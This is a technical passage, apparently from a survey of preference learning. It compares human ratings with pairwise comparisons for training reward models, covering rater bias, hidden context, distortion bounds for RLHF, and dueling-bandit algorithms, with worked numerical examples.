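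A coarse scale can hide differences that raters do notice. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores in Wang and colleagues' data, annotators still consistently preferred one response. The researchers also found that preferences computed from the scores were less useful for training than preferences collected directly. A finer scale might recover some of this information without changing the raters' bias.

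Comparisons can train a better reward model than scores even when the labels contain no human error. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that had access to the true reward. The program reported either the exact total reward of each clip or only which of two clips had the higher total. The data-processing argument applies fully here, because the program computed the comparisons from the scores. Yet on simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on scores. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scale of the rewards varied so much that exact scores were hard to fit. On Atari games, where they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

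Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, also generated ratings and comparisons from the same true reward, but they sorted the ratings into ten grades. Across ten simulated control and driving tasks, the different kinds of feedback were competitive with one another. Limiting the ratings to ten grades may have removed the fitting problem that Christiano and colleagues encountered. The two-action theorem doesn't cover either experiment, because both involve many-step tasks and neural networks. Still, they show that comparisons can gain or lose an advantage without any change in human bias.

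A more direct test of the biased model would use items of known quality. Suppose raters have the flat-topped bias 1 − (1 − r)² and β = 1. An item of quality 0.5 should then beat one of quality 0.4 in 52.7% of comparisons, but an item of quality 1 should beat one of quality 0.9 in only 50.2%. Unbiased raters would choose the better item 52.5% of the time in both cases. A few thousand comparisons of each pair would be enough to distinguish biased raters from unbiased ones, and the difference would be easier to see with more consistent raters.

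## Raters with different scales and different tastes

The models so far treat all raters as one person, but real datasets combine many people's judgements. Raters may agree about how good each reply is and still use the scale differently, or they may want different things from a reply. A developer would want to correct for differences in scale, but differences in taste are part of what the assistant should learn.

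### Strict and generous raters

*Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a common reason for using comparisons, which is that ratings are inconsistent from one annotator to another. A simple model of this inconsistency adds a slope to the rater bias in Li and colleagues' additive model, so that rater i gives reply a the score

b_i + k_i · r(s, a) + noise

The offset b_i is that bias, which is negative for a strict rater. The slope k_i is always positive and determines how far apart the rater scores good and bad replies.

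Suppose three raters judge replies A and B to the wine message. The true reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. All slopes are 1, and there is no noise.

| Rater | Offset | Score for A | Score for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If everyone scores both replies, A's average is 0.2 higher than B's, which is correct. But if the first two raters score only A and the third scores only B, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.8. Of the six ways to split the raters so that each reply gets at least one score, two put the worse reply ahead.

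In a comparison, the same person judges both replies, so the offset cancels, just as a constant added to every reward does. All three raters prefer A. The slope still scales the gap between the replies, so a rater with a slope of 0.2 responds to a gap of only 0.04. That rater chooses less consistently but still picks A more often than B.

If the developer assigns raters to replies at random, the offsets act as extra noise. Let σ_b be their standard deviation. With n ratings, each from a different person, the variance of the estimated gap rises from 4σ_c²/n to 4(σ_c² + σ_b²)/n. For a small gap, a comparison made by privately scoring both replies is then worth

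(4/π) · (1 + σ_b²/σ_c²) ratings.

Without offsets this is 1.27, as before. Per reply read, such a comparison is better than a rating once σ_b exceeds about 0.76σ_c. If the assignment isn't random, for example because a strict team scores all the replies from one model, the offsets act as a bias instead of noise.

### Centring each rater's scores

A developer can get the same benefit from ratings by asking each person to score both replies and subtracting one score from the other. With n/2 people and n ratings, the variance returns to 4σ_c²/n, its value without offsets.

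When raters see replies to different messages, the developer can instead use each rater's average score to estimate that rater's offset, then subtract it. This helps only if each rater has given enough scores. Suppose that true rewards vary between replies with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise has the same standard deviation, and σ_b is 0.25. Subtracting the offset removes 0.25² = 0.0625 of variance, but estimating it from J other scores by the same rater adds (0.3² + 0.3²)/J = 0.18/J. The correction makes the scores worse when J is 1 or 2 and improves them when J is 3 or more. With 20 other scores, the added variance is only 0.009.

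John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, cite this as an example of the problems small samples cause. They add that real miscalibration is often too complicated to describe with an offset and a slope.

### Scores on unknown scales

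Wang and Shah proved that scores can contain useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks the items, even without any assumptions about people's scales. Many researchers had believed they could not. In Wang and Shah's model, each reviewer has a separate, unknown function that turns true quality into a score, and it can have any shape as long as better items get higher scores.

Suppose two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better. Choosing the item with the higher score can be just as bad. If qualities lie between 0 and 1 and the second reviewer adds 1 to every score, that reviewer's item always gets the higher score but is the better item only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case.

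A randomised rule does. If the scores differ by g, it picks the item with the higher score with probability

1/2 + g / [2(1 + g)]

With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the scores differ by 1.2 when the generous reviewer gets the better item and by 0.8 when that reviewer gets the worse one. The rule is more likely to pick the higher-scored item when the gap is larger, so it picks the better item 77% of the time in the first case and 28% in the second, for an average of 52.5%. If the generous reviewer adds 10 instead of 1, the average falls to 50.08%, barely better than chance.

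The same idea can improve a ranking of many items when each reviewer scores one pair. The method starts with a ranking that agrees with every reviewer's order, then uses the scores to order neighbouring items where the reviewers' orders don't determine which comes first. If all true rankings are equally likely, it recovers the complete ranking more often than any method that uses only the orders, whatever the reviewers' scales.

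This protection makes the randomised rule less accurate than choosing the higher score when reviewers are well calibrated. In a simulation with two calibrated reviewers, the randomised rule reduced the error rate from 50% to about 38%, while choosing the higher score would have made no errors. When one reviewer added 1 to every score, the randomised rule had an error rate of about 46%, and choosing the higher score was no better than guessing.

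The theorems also assume that a person's scores put items in the same order as that person's comparisons would. Wang and Shah, who had peer review in mind, note that this assumption may not hold for quick crowdsourced tasks. It seems not to have held in the Mechanical Turk tasks with circles and piano notes. When it holds, unknown scales alone don't make comparisons better than two scores from the same person.

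### A majority with mild preferences

Now suppose raters use the scale identically but want different things. A message can get a short reply or a long one. Each rater has their own reward for each reply, which economists call its *utility*.

| Group | Utility of short reply | Utility of long reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

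If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, the short reply wins 60% of comparisons. But the long reply has much higher average utility, so averaging honest ratings would select it.

Inconsistent choices can correct the mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4, where β measures how consistently people choose, the majority picks the short reply 60% of the time and the minority picks it 4% of the time, so the short reply wins only 37% of all comparisons. The minority chooses more consistently because its preference is stronger, and this lowers the short reply's overall win rate. The short reply wins overall only if members of the majority choose it more than five times in six, which requires β to be above about 16, so more consistent raters can lead the learner to a worse policy.

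### Hidden context and the Borda count

In this example, the learner doesn't know which group a rater belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the training data. One of their examples is an assistant that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms poorer students a great deal.

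With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons provably ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply.

The Borda winner is the majority's choice when there are two replies, but it may not be when there are three. For example, if 60% of people rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then the Borda winner is B, even though 60% rank A first.

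| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The fitted model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If the developer removes C from the dataset, the model ranks A first. The assistant can therefore learn to send a different reply depending on whether the dataset includes one that nobody would choose.

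The Borda order does match the order of average utilities when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions are more plausible for random error than for groups with opposing tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, no method can recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the 60–40 example, if people always choose the reply they prefer, the data look the same whether the minority's preference is strong or weak. By contrast, fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers the average utility.

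Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters receive. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data.

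Their remedy is to predict a range of possible rewards for each reply instead of a single number. Judging replies by the bottom of this range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This resembles pessimism, but the reason for caution here is disagreement among raters, which more data would not remove.

### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with *distortion*, a quantity from voting theory. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the 60–40 example, choosing the short reply gives a ratio of 0.66/0.40, or 1.65.

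They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that each person makes one comparison. Even with an unlimited number of people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
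| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The loss comes from the shape of the logistic function. With β = 4, a utility gap of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better reply by one percentage point above 50%. A gap of 1 is 100 times larger but raises it by only 48 points. Pooled comparisons therefore give mild preferences too much weight relative to strong ones.

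To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues balance a minority with a strong preference against a majority with a mild one. For example, suppose 41% of people value a special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 59% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.4. With β = 4, every pair of replies splits almost 50–50, and a small adjustment to the group sizes makes the split exact. The special reply has an average utility of 0.41 and the others have 0.24, but nothing in the data identifies it, so a learner choosing among 100 replies can only guess. The ratio here is about 1.7, and it approaches 2.07 as the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority gets smaller.

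*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average. The more common approach, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and then trains a policy to maximise that reward. If the policy can change freely, RLHF selects the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above.

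RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting behaviour. Suppose there are three replies, X, Y and Z, and β = 10. Nearly everyone values X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but two people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The starting policy almost never sends Z, so the assistant has to choose between X and Y, but almost all comparisons involve Z. Because of the few people who prefer Y, Y beats Z in 0.025% of their comparisons, while X beats Z in 0.022%. If direct comparisons of X and Y are rare enough, the reward model ranks Y above X, although X has 500 times the average utility of Y.

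This failure requires a dataset very different from what the starting policy would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Their lower bound for all methods assumes one comparison per person. With several comparisons from each person, a method might identify the minority from patterns in individual answers, though the bound still applies to NLHF and RLHF. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, derive a related loss without any disagreement between raters.

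### Different policies for different people

Comparisons lose less when the assistant can give different people different replies. In the 60–40 example, sending each group its favourite reply gives an average utility of 0.72, more than sending either reply to everyone.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for users whose group memberships are known and may overlap. The method still needs only one comparison per person. With enough data, it gives every group the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite reply and the policy is allowed to send it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

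An experiment tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and generating comparisons from them. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with NLHF, and 1.12 when choosing a coffee at random. NLHF, which learns one policy for everyone, therefore left some group worse off than random choice did.

When group memberships are unknown, a learner can try to infer them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tested a method that learns patterns from earlier users and applies them to new ones. By the last quarter of arrivals, the method's excess regret per user was 27% to 31% lower than that of learning about each user separately. The gain was largest when users fell into a few distinct types.

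### Several imperfect sources

Other recent results assume that there is one correct objective and that each source of preferences departs from it to some extent. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets one comparison from each of M sources in each of K rounds. A source's probability of preferring an option may differ from the correct one, but these differences may add up to at most ω over all rounds. In a bandit, regret is of the order of

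√(K/M) + ω

apart from logarithms and the number of features. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on K, M and ω.

With 10,000 rounds and ω = 20, the two terms are equal at 25 sources, and adding more sources than that has little effect. A learner that pools the comparisons as if they were all correct can have regret on the order of ω√K, which is 2,000 here. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons the learner is very uncertain about, because errors in those comparisons do the most damage.

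Over 10,000 rounds, however, ω = 20 allows an average error of only 0.2 percentage points per comparison. If a source is off by five points in every round, ω reaches 500 over the same period and keeps growing in proportion to K, so the guarantee no longer implies that the loss per round shrinks. A lasting difference in taste would have this effect, and Shi and colleagues leave such differences to future work.

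Raters may also misreport their preferences to gain influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is well known for the Borda count. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) designed a weighting system that makes honest answers the best strategy and keeps regret to the order of √T over T rounds. The system adjusts each worker's weight after checking their answers against the truth, such as later data from traffic sensors, but no such check exists for whether a short reply is better than a long one.

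Anand, Luo and Saha (2026), in *One Good Source is All You Need*, study ratings from sources with different, unknown amounts of noise. Their learner's regret is nearly as low as if it had known the least noisy source from the start. But the theorem assumes that no source has an offset. If one source consistently rates low, a learner that uses it mostly for one action will underestimate that action.

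### Strong preferences or stretched scales

When raters use the scale differently and each scores only one or two replies to different messages, comparisons have the advantage over ratings. Differences in taste favour ratings, because an average rating can reflect how strongly people feel, but only if a given score means the same thing to everyone.

In the 60–40 example, the minority's ratings differ by 0.8 and the majority's by 0.1. Suppose the minority's preference is as mild as the majority's, but its members exaggerate every difference eightfold. The short reply then has the higher average utility, by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Averaging the ratings still selects the long reply, while comparisons based on true preferences select the short one. The ratings would be the same if the minority's preference were eight times as strong as the majority's, so we can't tell from them alone which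 reply is better.

Centring doesn't help, because it leaves the gap between each person's two ratings unchanged. Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 would correct the exaggeration, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly people prefer one reply. The short reply would average 0.6 and the long one 0.4, as in a vote. The same happens if everyone tries to get their way by giving their favourite reply the top score and the other the bottom score.

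## Choosing actions while learning: comparisons against direct rewards

An online learner chooses which replies people judge, so it can collect feedback on those whose quality is uncertain. But users receive every poor reply it tries, and the resulting loss adds to its regret. With ratings, the learner shows one reply per round and observes its score, whereas with comparisons, a setting called a *dueling bandit*, it shows two and observes only which one wins.

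### The cost of a duel

Average regret counts the shortfall of both replies, while weak regret counts only that of the better one. In the wine example, showing A with C adds 0.35 to average regret and nothing to weak regret. Weak regret suits an assistant whose users read both replies and keep the one they like. Average regret is never smaller than weak regret, so any upper bound on it also applies to weak regret.

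*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced both measures, defining them with probabilities instead of rewards, so this version needs no reward scale. Each reply's penalty is the best reply's chance of beating it minus one half. If A is the best reply and beats B 55% of the time and C 67% of the time, showing B with C gives a total penalty of 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22. Later papers average the two penalties instead of adding them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the penalty for a nearly optimal reply is about a quarter of the gap between its reward and the best reply's.

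A learner that uses comparisons adds nothing to average regret only when it compares the best reply with itself, which in practice means showing one reply. Either outcome is then equally likely, so the learner gets no information from the comparison. But a learner that uses ratings improves its estimate of the best reply each time it sends that reply.

### From search engines to ordinary bandits

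Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, named the problem and applied it to web search. A click is a poor rating because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. But a search engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and measure which method's results get more clicks.

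Their algorithm keeps one current ranking method, described by d numbers, and compares it with a version that has a small random change. If the changed version wins, the algorithm moves the current method a small step toward it. Its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). In simulations with d = 50, it did about as well as similar methods that were given the exact probability of winning instead of a single outcome.

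Yue, Broder and colleagues proved a regret bound of order (K/ε) log T for choosing among K fixed actions, with a matching lower bound, where ε is the best action's chance of beating the runner-up, minus one half. Their method compares a current favourite with each remaining action in turn. It drops actions that clearly lose, and an action that clearly wins becomes the new favourite.

This bound is useful when ε is large. Most later bounds hold for any gap and grow like √T, because a gap of about 1/√T is too small to detect in T rounds and can add 1/√T to the regret in each round.

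Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, showed that an algorithm for ordinary bandits can do most of the work. Their method, Doubler, has three rules:

1. Divide the rounds into epochs, each twice as long as the one before.
2. Draw the left action at random from the right-hand actions of the previous epoch.
3. Let an ordinary bandit algorithm choose the right action, and give it a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

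The proof assumes a linear link function, in which an action with reward r beats one with reward u with probability (1 + r − u)/2. Within an epoch, the left actions come from a fixed distribution with average reward m, so a right action with reward r wins with probability (1 + r − m)/2. The best action therefore wins most often, and choosing right actions amounts to an ordinary bandit problem in which every gap between rewards is half its true size. As the algorithm's choices improve, the left actions in the next epoch improve too.

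Doubler increases the ordinary algorithm's regret by only a constant factor if that regret grows like √T, but by a factor of log T if it grows like log T. A simpler method, Sparring, has two ordinary algorithms each choose one of the two actions to be compared. It did best in the experiments of Ailon and colleagues, but they could only conjecture a regret bound for it.

### Turning comparisons back into rewards

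Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extended this idea to problems with many steps and to other link functions, including the logistic one. They place an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. The interface stores one fixed reference outcome and the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new outcome, the interface works as follows:

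1. Check whether all the reward functions in the set nearly agree on how far the outcome is ahead of the reference. If they do, return that value without asking anyone.
2. If they don't, have raters compare the outcome with the reference many times.
3. Convert the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the link function, return it, and remove the reward functions that no longer fit.

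The algorithm needs no more interactions with its environment than it would with real rewards. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is at most

κ²d²/g²

where g is the reward error that the algorithm can tolerate and κ is the curvature constant, one over the smallest slope of the link function. The letter d stands for the *eluder dimension*, roughly how many observations in a row can each surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. For a linear reward, it is about the number of features. With 10 features, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula gives about 260,000 comparisons. It doesn't grow with the number of steps that the algorithm takes, which helps when simulated steps are cheap and raters are expensive.

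The interface requires a known link function with some minimum slope. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify. The fixed reference is also awkward for an assistant, because raters may have to judge whether a reply about wine stains is better than one about the South African president.

When no reward function explains people's choices, the goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats on average, as in Nash learning from human feedback. If preferences depend only on the final outcome, two copies of an ordinary algorithm can find such a policy by playing each other, much as in Sparring. Unlike Sparring, this method has a proof, which requires that each copy can cope with rewards that change as its opponent learns.

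### The curvature constant

As in the offline bounds, κ is large when some comparisons are nearly certain. If rewards lie between −S and S, the largest possible difference is 2S, and κ is about e^(2S).

| Range of rewards | Best action's chance of beating the worst | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 73% | 5.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 88% | 9.5 |
| −2 to 2 | 98% | 57 |
| −5 to 5 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

Several earlier algorithms for linear rewards with d features have regret bounds of order κd√T. One of them, from *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024), tries actions that are best under a randomly drawn reward function. The bounds include κ because the proofs treat every comparison as no more informative than one between the best action and the worst.

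For d = 10 and S = 5, this bound is about 220,000√T. Any learner's regret is at most 10 per round, so it can't exceed 10T. The bound is below 10T only after about 485 million rounds.

### How GINOP chooses pairs

Ben Yahmed and colleagues removed κ from the main part of the bound with an algorithm called GINOP. It works with one fixed set of actions, so the context never changes. Each round has four steps:

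1. Fit a reward function f̂ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Form the set of reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as f̂ does.
3. For every pair of actions x and x′, find the largest disagreement within this set about the difference between their rewards. Call it ω(x, x′).
4. Show the pair with the highest value of f̂(x) + f̂(x′) + ω(x, x′).

The first two terms favour good actions, and the third favours pairs whose comparison would reduce uncertainty about how they differ. The difference between an action and itself is known to be zero, so ω(x, x) = 0.

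Suppose the fitted rewards of wine replies A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and ω is 0.5 for A and B, 0.9 for A and C, and 1.0 for B and C. The scores are then 1.9 for A with B, 1.8 for A with C, 1.7 for B with C, and 1.6 for A with itself, so GINOP shows A and B. Suppose that after more comparisons ω has fallen to 0.15 for A and B and to 0.6 for A and C. Those pairs now score 1.55 and 1.5, below the 1.6 for A with itself, so GINOP shows A alone. It switches to A alone only when A's fitted lead over each rival exceeds the uncertainty about that lead, which means every plausible reward function ranks A first.

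The selection rule also limits the regret. Let x⋆ be the best action. Its true lead over x is at most its fitted lead plus ω(x⋆, x), and the same goes for x′. Because GINOP preferred the pair (x, x′) to both (x⋆, x′) and (x, x⋆), the two fitted leads together can't exceed

2ω(x, x′) − ω(x⋆, x′) − ω(x⋆, x).

When we add the terms, those with x⋆ cancel, so the average regret of the round is at most ω(x, x′). The learner's regret can therefore be large only in rounds where it still had much to learn.

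How fast ω shrinks depends on the slope of the logistic function at the pairs GINOP shows. If the average regret of a round is ρ, the two actions' rewards differ by at most 2ρ, and the slope is at least 1/4 − ρ/2. For a reward difference of 0.2, the slope is 0.248, almost the maximum of 1/4. The slope can be as low as 1/22,028 only if one of the two actions is far worse than the best, and GINOP stops showing such pairs once it has learned enough about them. The regret from those early rounds still depends on κ.

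For linear rewards, the resulting bound is of the order

d√T + κd³

and the first term matches a lower bound of the order d√T, which Ben Yahmed and colleagues credit to *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*. No algorithm can therefore improve on the rate at which regret grows in the long run, apart from logarithms.

### As efficient as direct rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly, with regret of order d√T in both cases. This is true when T is large enough, but T may have to be enormous.

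With d = 10 and S = 5 again, and including the slope of 1/4, the first term is 2d√T, or 20√T, and the second is about 22 million. If we ignore other constants and logarithms, the second term is larger until about 1.2 trillion rounds. The first term overtakes it after about 8 million rounds with S = 2, and after about 230,000 with S = 1.

The new bound is still a large improvement. For S = 5, it falls below the trivial limit of 10T after about 2.2 million rounds, compared with 485 million for the older bounds. After a billion rounds, it is about 300 times smaller. The κd³ term may be an artefact of this algorithm or its proof, since the lower bound doesn't contain it. Some online methods from 2025 avoid exponential dependence on the range of rewards, which suggests that the term can shrink.

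Both kinds of regret grow like d√T, but this shared rate also hides the effect of noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the reward scale, one comparison of two nearly equal replies is worth only 0.09 ratings.

In experiments with linear rewards, GINOP had lower regret than three earlier algorithms. Each run had 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, with S = 2 and d = 10, 15 or 20, and results were averaged over 20 runs. GINOP performed far better than its guarantee, since with d = 10 the κd³ term alone is about 57,000, while no learner's regret could exceed 8,000 in 2,000 rounds. It also beat two methods from *Neural Dueling Bandits*, which estimate the reward with a neural network. In a test with a smooth nonlinear reward, it did about as well as an existing method whose regret bound also avoids κ. None of these tests included a learner that saw rewards directly, so they don't measure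 how efficient comparisons are relative to ratings.

### When nearly every reply gets approval

Comparisons can beat direct feedback by a wide margin when the direct feedback is a yes or a no. Suppose users can approve of a reply with a thumbs-up button, and the probability of approval is p = Λ(r), where r is the reply's reward. This probability levels off at high rewards, so it differs little between a good reply and a better one.

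Take two replies whose rewards differ by a small amount Δ, both with approval rates near p. With n approval votes, half for each reply, the difference between the two approval rates has variance 4p(1 − p)/n. The slope of the logistic function at this point is p(1 − p), so the estimate of Δ has variance

4/(n · p(1 − p)).

With n comparisons the replies are nearly even, the slope is 1/4, and the variance is 4/n. One comparison is therefore worth

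1/(p(1 − p)) approval votes.

| Approval rate | Votes that one comparison replaces |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 99% | 101 |

For example, suppose two replies have rewards that differ by 0.2 and approval rates of 98.9% and 99.1%. A developer who accepts a 5% chance of choosing the worse reply needs about 27,000 votes or about 270 comparisons. Each comparison requires reading two replies, so the advantage per reply read is about 50 to 1.

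The advantage of comparisons over approval votes grows as the learner improves. Approval votes become less informative as replies get better, while comparisons between two good replies are the most informative because either reply is about equally likely to be preferred.

The same effect appears in regret bounds. For learners that see yes-or-no rewards, Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a bound on regret in lost approvals with leading term d√(p(1 − p)T), where p is the best action's approval rate. Dividing by the slope p(1 − p) converts this term to lost reward, giving d√(T/(p(1 − p))). As p rises from 50% to 99%, the converted term grows from 2d√T to about 10d√T, while the leading term for comparisons stays at 2d√T. This growth doesn't affect a developer who cares only about the approval rate, because the regret in lost approvals shrinks as p approaches 1.

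These results assume that approvals and comparisons share one scale: if a person approves of a reply with probability Λ(r), they prefer it to another reply with probability Λ(r − r′). People may be less consistent when they compare. If they prefer the first reply with probability Λ(β(r − r′)), where β < 1, one comparison is worth β²/(p(1 − p)) approval votes, where p is the approval rate. At an approval rate of 99%, comparisons are still better than votes if β is above 0.1.

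Comparisons do worse when the rater privately decides whether to approve of each reply and flips a coin if both get the same verdict. The better reply then wins with probability 1/2 plus half the difference in approval rates. At an approval rate of p, one comparison is worth 4p(1 − p) votes, which is 1 vote at 50% and 0.04 at 99%. So at 99%, a comparison can be worth anything from about 100 votes to 0.04, depending on whether people notice differences between two replies they would approve of.

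### Asking less often

Regret measures what users lose, but raters' time also costs money. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm that limits both. AURORA keeps the set of preference functions that fit the answers so far and lists every action that is best under at least one of them. If the list has only one action, AURORA plays it without requesting a comparison. Otherwise, it draws two actions from the list and asks a rater to compare them.

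Let A be the number of actions, E the eluder dimension and Δ the smallest margin by which the best action is preferred to any other in any context. Apart from logarithms, the number of questions is at most of the order of the smaller of

T and A³E²W³/Δ²

where W measures how cautiously the algorithm discards preference functions. The regret is similarly limited by the smaller of two expressions, one growing like √(AT) and the other inversely proportional to Δ. So if every message has a clearly best reply, the learner eventually stops asking.

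Sekhari and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with regret on the order of √(AT) must ask on the order of A/Δ² questions on some problem, which matches the upper bound's dependence on Δ. The other factors leave a wide gap between the two bounds. With three actions, E = 3 and Δ = 0.2, A/Δ² is 75, while the upper bound is about 6,000 before including W. For the logistic link function, the paper's formula gives W above 3,000, and multiplying by W³ brings the upper bound above 10^14. For any realistic number of rounds, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the algorithm asks at most one question per round.

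Requiring a clear margin in every context is also strict, because many messages have two replies that are about equally good. A second theorem drops this requirement but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the number of close calls. If 1% of a million messages are close calls and there are three actions, the bound again allows a question in every round.

A similar algorithm for ratings has slightly better bounds. Sekhari and colleagues attribute the difference to there being about A² pairs of actions to compare but only A actions to rate.

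Another way to reduce the work is to ask for comparisons in batches. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies tasks with many steps, where raters compare whole sequences of actions. The algorithm draws a plausible reward function at random, trains a policy for it, and compares its behaviour with the previous policy's. An improved version collects many pairs, selects the most informative, and sends them to several raters at once. The basic version's regret bound is of order √(κd³T), so the leading term still grows with κ, but only as its square root. In simulations, the method was competitive with learning from true rewards and needed few comparisons.

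### Using ratings and comparisons together

A developer can use both kinds of feedback. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, studied a learner that picks one action to rate and a separate pair to compare in every round. Its total regret is α times the regret from the rated actions plus (1 − α) times the regret from the compared pairs, where α reflects how serious each kind of mistake is.

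Each inferior action has two gaps. Its rating gap, Δ_R, is the best action's average reward minus its own. Its comparison gap, Δ_D, is the probability that the best action beats it, minus one half. The model assumes only that the action with the higher average reward is more likely to win. If the best action is also the most useful opponent for each inferior one, the regret is at least of the order of log T times the sum, over the inferior actions, of

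the smaller of α/Δ_R and (1 − α)/Δ_D.

The learner thus needs to incur only the smaller of the two regrets for each action. To rule out an action, it must collect a fixed amount of evidence, and evidence from ratings and comparisons adds up. Each source has its own regret per unit of evidence, so the learner minimizes regret by collecting all the evidence from the source with the lower rate.

Suppose α = 1/2, and there are two inferior actions with the following gaps.

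| Action | Rating gap | Comparison gap | Cost with ratings | Cost with comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.02 | 0.05 | 25 | 10 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 5 |

The learner incurs a regret of 26.25 if it rules out both actions using only ratings, and 15 if it uses only comparisons. Using comparisons for the first action and ratings for the second lowers the regret to 11.25.

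The learner doesn't know the gaps in advance, so it has to learn which kind of feedback incurs less regret. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give two algorithms. ElimFusion keeps one list of candidates and removes an action as soon as either kind of feedback shows that it is inferior. This is simple, but the comparison term in its regret bound is too large by a factor of the number of actions. DecoFusion estimates both gaps for each action and explores it with the kind of feedback that appears to incur less regret. Its regret matches the lower bound above up to a constant.

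If one kind of feedback adds no regret, DecoFusion's total regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs. Comparisons might add none, for instance, if paid raters see the pairs and users don't. The learner can then explore with comparisons in every round while sending users the action that currently looks best. The comparisons keep improving its estimates, and the chance of sending the wrong action falls quickly enough to keep total regret bounded.

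## What comparisons do not reveal: how much better

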